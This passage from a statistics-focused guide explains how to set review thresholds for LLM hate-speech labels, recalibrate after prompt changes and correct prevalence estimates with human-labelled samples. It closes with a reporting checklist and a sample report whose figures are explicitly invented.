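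Suppose a site would do up to 50 reviews to avoid leaving up one hateful comment, and up to 5 to avoid removing a harmless one. A wrong "not hateful" label leaves up a hateful comment, so the threshold for that label is 1 − 1/50 = 0.98. A wrong "hateful" label removes a harmless comment, so the threshold for that label is 1 − 1/5 = 0.80. The site needs both thresholds, because any single value would be too strict for one label or too lax for the other.

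If moderators can't read everything below the thresholds, they should start with the comments where a review prevents the most damage on average, which are not always the ones with the least confident labels. Reviewing a "not hateful" label with a confidence of 0.95 prevents a net 0.05 × 50 − 1 = 1.5 reviews' worth of damage on average, while reviewing a "hateful" label with a confidence of 0.75 prevents only 0.25 × 5 − 1 = 0.25.

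Moderators also make mistakes. If both kinds of error cost C and a moderator is right with probability a, a review costs R + (1 − a) × C on average. The threshold becomes

p > a − R / C.

If avoiding one error is worth 20 reviews, the review threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.85 when the moderator is right 90% of the time rather than always. This assumes the moderator is equally reliable on every comment, which is unlikely when people disagree about what is hateful. On comments that split annotators 6 to 4, a randomly chosen moderator matches the majority label only 60% of the time. If the majority label is the reference and the model usually predicts it, sending those comments to one moderator would make the final labels less accurate. Yu and colleagues prove that, in general, reviews raise accuracy only if the reviewers are more accurate than the model on the items they receive.

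One experiment shows why ranking errors better does not always lead to better decisions. The task was to predict whether the Columbia River would be too warm for salmon on a given day. The experiment counted a missed warm day as a loss equal to 100 reviews and a false alarm as a loss equal to 3. It compared the classifier's own confidence with a second model trained to predict the classifier's errors from six kinds of signal. The second model ranked the errors better, with an AUROC of 0.889 against 0.869, but its decisions led to a higher average loss, equal to 0.567 reviews per day against 0.416. It sent 44% of days to a reviewer, while the confidence rule sent 31%.

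For a day predicted to be safe, the threshold was a 1% probability of error, and the second model had only about 100 errors to learn from. A moderation site could have the same difficulty, since serious errors call for a low threshold, where wrong labels are rarest. To be 95% sure that at least 98% of the labels it accepts are correct, a site would have to check about 150 of them and find no errors.

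### A new prompt needs a new threshold

The formula gives a threshold for the true probability of being correct, so the site must either calibrate its scores or find the matching cut-off on the raw scores. In the ten-label example, four of the five labels scored 0.9 were right, as were two of the five scored 0.6. Suppose the site would do up to four reviews to prevent one error, which means a label needs a 75% chance of being right to be accepted without review. Only the labels scored 0.9 meet that threshold, so a cut-off of 0.8 on the raw scores works. It accepts half the labels, and 80% of those are right.

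Now suppose a new prompt lowers every score by 0.15 and changes no label:

| | Labels accepted | Errors accepted | Reviews | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores, cut-off 0.8 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Lowered scores, cut-off 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Lowered scores, cut-off 0.65 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 9 |

With the old cut-off, moderators have to read twice as many comments, even though the model's answers are the same. A prompt that raised the 0.6 scores to 0.85 would do more damage, because the site would then accept all ten labels, including the four wrong ones, at a cost of 16.

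The site should therefore also refit the threshold after any change of prompt, using the labelled comments from the paired test of the two prompts. Kim and Kang add that a threshold set on a model's own answers does not carry over to answers from other sources. A site that uses one model to check another program's labels needs a separate threshold for that task.

### What weak ranking costs

Refitting the threshold cannot make up for scores that rank right and wrong labels poorly. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) simulated 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong. They drew the confidence scores of right and wrong answers from two overlapping distributions, then corrected the scores with isotonic regression. The corrected scores were almost perfectly calibrated, but their AUROC was only 0.71.

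Yona and colleagues then raised the threshold until accepted errors fell from 25% of all answers to 5%. This meant discarding 52% of the right answers. For a site with 1,000 comments, the result would be:

| | Accepted | Sent to people |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 360 | 390 |
| Wrong labels | 50 | 200 |

A moderation site would keep the 390 correct labels, but its moderators would have to read those comments just to confirm the model's labels.

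The 5% is a share of all 1,000 comments, but about 12% of the 410 accepted labels are wrong. If the site wanted at most 5% errors among the labels it accepts, it could accept only about 21 of the 1,000 with the same score distributions. The definition of the error rate therefore matters a lot, although the figure of 21 depends heavily on how many wrong answers have very high scores, which will differ between models.

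Better ranking reduces the loss of right answers slowly. At an AUROC of 0.85, reaching the same 5% error target still means discarding about 28% of the right answers, and the loss falls below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more. Yona and colleagues report that published methods mostly reach AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.85 on factual questions. The Qwen3-32B scores in the earlier classification tests had even lower AUROCs, between 0.57 and 0.69. Because a method with a seemingly good AUROC can still discard a very large share of right answers, Yona and colleagues advise researchers to publish the whole curve of right answers lost at each error rate.

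They also argue for giving an answer with an honest expression of doubt, as an alternative to accepting or withholding it. A doubtful label has limited use for a site that must either keep or remove a comment, but researchers estimating how common hate speech is across a million comments can use one if they don't treat it as fact.

### Estimating totals from uncertain labels

Relying only on a model's labels can give a badly wrong answer even when the model agrees fairly well with people. In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o to label whether news headlines agreed that global warming is a serious concern. They then tested whether headlines with words such as "expert" and "proven" were more likely to agree. GPT-4o matched the human labels better on this task than on the study's other two, with a Cohen's kappa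 of 0.57. Yet its labels showed a positive relationship between these words and agreement, while the human labels showed a negative one.

Researchers can correct the estimate by having people label part of the collection. Suppose a model classifies 1,500 of 10,000 comments as hateful. Its confidence is high for 8,000 of the comments and low for the other 2,000. People label 200 randomly chosen comments from the high-confidence group and 300 from the low-confidence group.

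| | Comments | Labelled by people | Comments each one stands for | Excess "hateful" labels in the sample | Estimated excess in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 8,000 | 200 | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Unsure | 2,000 | 300 | 6.67 | 45 | 300 |

The model labelled about 380 too many comments as hateful, so the corrected estimate is 1,120, or 11.2%. Without the weights, scaling up the excess of 47 in the sample of 500 would give an excess of 940, which is too high because the sample deliberately over-represents difficult comments.

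In general, let m be the model's label for a comment (1 for hateful, 0 for not), h the human label, and π the comment's chance of selection. The estimate is the average over all comments of

m + (h − m) / π for comments that people labelled, and m for the others.

On average, this estimate equals the share that people would have called hateful if they had labelled everything, however biased the model is. A better model makes the estimate more precise.

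#### Letting confidence choose what people label

Gligorić and colleagues call their version confidence-driven inference. GPT-4o labels each text, and a second prompt asks for the probability that the label is right. People then label a first batch, from which a small program learns how the stated confidence relates to errors. After that, each text's chance of being selected for human labeling is proportional to the square root of its predicted squared error, and the program updates its predictions after every 50 to 100 human labels. The confidence scores therefore don't have to be calibrated, but they do have to contain some information about errors. The method also multiplies the model's labels by a number between 0 and 1, chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible, with 0 removing the model's labels from the estimate entirely.

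They tested the method on five quantities, with 500 human labels for each. The gain in the table is the percentage of extra human labels needed to reach the same precision without the model. A gain of 30% means that 500 labels with the model gave the same precision as 650 without it. The comparison method chose texts at random and always used the model's labels in full. The last column shows how often a 90% confidence interval computed from GPT-4o's labels alone contained the answer from the full set of human labels.

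| Quantity | Gain, confidence-driven | Gain, random choice | Intervals correct, GPT-4o alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of hedging on politeness | 30% | −17% | 52% |
| Effect of "we" and "us" on politeness | 319% | −8% | 69% |
| Wording and agreement on global warming | 103% | 14% | 0% |
| Share of left-leaning news | 30% | 21% | 2% |
| Share of right-leaning news | 64% | 61% | 90% |

The confidence-driven intervals contained the true value 91% to 97% of the time. In all five cases, the method needed at least 25% fewer human labels to reach the same precision.

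The experiment does not show how much of the gain came from the confidence scores, because the comparison method lacked both the confidence-based selection and the adjustable weight on the model's labels. The weight alone could prevent losses such as the −17%. When the researchers added random noise to the confidence scores, the gain shrank but remained positive, which they attribute to the weight.

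Later work gives more reason to doubt that selecting by uncertainty score beats selecting at random. A comment with a 1 in 200 chance of selection counts 200 times when it is chosen, so a few comments that the model got confidently wrong can make the estimate very noisy. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, found in a US post-election survey example that choosing people by a poor uncertainty score did worse than choosing at random. They propose blending the two rules according to how good the scores turn out to be. Sfyraki and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, compared purely random selection with an equal blend on three real datasets and one artificial one, and random selection gave intervals that were about as narrow, and often slightly narrower. Neither paper's survey example used a language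 model's stated confidence, but random selection is simpler and a sensible default until a site has evidence that its scores predict errors.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, independently tested confidence-driven inference on labelling tasks from published social science. Without correction, analyses that used model labels found a significant effect in 30% to 38% of cases where none existed. Confidence-driven inference reduced this to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. However, correction methods of this kind missed real effects more often, by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels, using only those labels gave the best balance of errors on average.

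As Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge, their method can give a worse estimate than a random human sample if the texts for people to label are chosen poorly. They claim that the method is never less accurate than human labels alone, but their safeguard only ensures that adding the model's labels doesn't make the estimate less accurate once people have labelled the chosen texts. A team that can afford 1,000 human labels should therefore also calculate the estimate from those labels alone, and explain any large difference.

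#### Keeping the probabilities

The correction can also use the model's probabilities instead of its labels. Suppose a model gives "hateful" a probability of 0.95 for one comment and 0.55 for another, and people call only the first hateful. With labels, the model's errors are 0 and 1. With probabilities, they are 0.05 and 0.55, and the sum of their squares falls from 1 to about 0.31. Smaller errors leave less for the human sample to correct, so the estimate varies less from sample to sample.

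Wang and Li applied this to regression, which estimates how an outcome differs between groups. They studied hate speech on three platforms, types of protest by year and region, and opinion in left-leaning, right-leaning and centrist news. They repeated the human sampling 2,000 times.

The error reductions of 3% to 21% in the first section came from the direct method, which puts the model's output straight into the correction. The learned method first trains a simple regression on the human labels to predict the human answer from the model's output and the group. To prevent overfitting, each text's prediction comes from a regression trained without that text's human label. With this method, probabilities reduced the error by only 0.6% to 4.1%, probably because the regression had already corrected much of the error in the bare labels.

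The learned method was still the safer choice. With probabilities, it was more accurate than using the same number of human labels alone in all nine combinations of model and dataset, whereas the direct method was less accurate than human labels alone on hate speech for two of the three models. At selected small budgets, using probabilities in the learned method saved about 6% to 12% of the human labels on the news data and 7% to 11% on the protest data. On hate speech with 150 labelled comments, it saved 5.7% for Claude Sonnet 5, 1.5% for Qwen3-32B and almost nothing for GPT-5.6 Luna. The probabilities are worth keeping even when the saving is small, because keeping them takes no extra work once the model has written them.

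Correcting an estimate does not always make it more accurate. On the protest data, the uncorrected estimates from all three models had smaller errors than the corrected ones, because the models' biases were small and the human sample added noise. A researcher could not have known this without human labels.

All these confidence intervals assume that the team fixes the number of human labels in advance. If the team keeps checking the result and stops labeling when the interval looks narrow enough, the interval can miss the true value more often than its confidence level allows. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) gives a method for estimating averages with intervals that remain valid whenever the team stops.

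### What to report

Readers need to know which models and prompts a team tried, as well as which ones it kept. Baumann and colleagues ran 18 models with several prompts each on 2,361 hypotheses. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant result. Even among the seven best models, the figure was 70%. Agreement between human annotators had no clear relationship with the risk of a wrong conclusion.

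When labels are subjective, results for different groups of annotators also matter. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) describes a method that collects more human labels from the demographic groups whose views the model predicts worst, then produces a corrected estimate and interval for each group.

| What to report | Reason |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, date and settings | A new version can change the scores even if the product's name stays the same |
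| Full prompt, including any persona and chat template, and every alternative tried | Small changes can move the scores, and trying many prompts makes a lucky result more likely |
| How the team obtained the score, where in the conversation, and how many replies it discarded | The same answer can get very different scores after different text, and discarded replies change which items the test covers |
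| Who made the reference labels, how many people labelled each item, their instructions, and how the team settled disagreements | Scores can be well calibrated against individual annotators and underconfident against the majority |
| Accuracy, calibration error with its binning rule, and AUROC, each with an interval | A good result on one measure can accompany a poor result on another, and small samples make all of them uncertain |
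| The same results for each predicted label | A common label can hide poor scores on a rare one |
| Results by annotator disagreement and, where known, annotator group | The model may be reliable only where people agree, or may match some groups better than others |
| Data used to choose the prompt, correct the scores and set the threshold | Results on those data will look better than results on new data |
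| Thresholds, assumed costs, share of labels accepted and errors among them | Another site with different costs can work out whether the system would suit it |

### A sample report

This example follows the list, with invented figures.

*System.* Model A, version of 3 November 2026, labelled comments as hateful or not hateful at temperature 0, with reasoning off. The prompt had no persona. The appendix contains its full text and the three other prompts the team tried. Confidence is the probability of "Yes" or "No" at the start of the assistant's turn, divided by the sum of the probabilities of both words. The team discarded no replies.

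*Data.* Two trained moderators labeled each comment using the site's written policy, and a third settled disagreements. The team used 600 comments to choose the prompt and fit Platt scaling separately for each label. It then tested both on 1,000 other comments drawn at random from October's posts. The site had no information about the moderators' backgrounds, so there are no results by group.

*Results.* Brackets give 95% intervals for the overall results. ECE uses ten bins with equal numbers of comments.

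| | Comments | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 92% (90–94%) | 0.02 (0.01–0.04) | 0.82 (0.77–0.86) |
| Labelled "not hateful" | 880 | 95% | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| Labelled "hateful" | 120 | 70% | 0.07 | 0.69 |
| Moderators agreed at first | 900 | 95% | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| Moderators disagreed at first | 100 | 65% | 0.16 | 0.58 |

The site counts a missed hateful comment as 50 reviews and a wrongful removal as 5, so it accepts a label without review when the model's confidence is at least 0.98 for "not hateful" or 0.80 for "hateful". Of the 1,000 test comments, it accepted 610 as "not hateful", with 9 errors, and 40 as "hateful", with 4 errors. Moderators would read the other 350. If they made no mistakes, the reviews and errors together would count as 820 reviews, compared with 1,000 for reading everything and 2,380 for accepting every label.

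The confidence scores are poor at ranking comments that moderators disagree about, so two moderators will read each such comment sent for review. The team will repeat the test after any change to the model or prompt.
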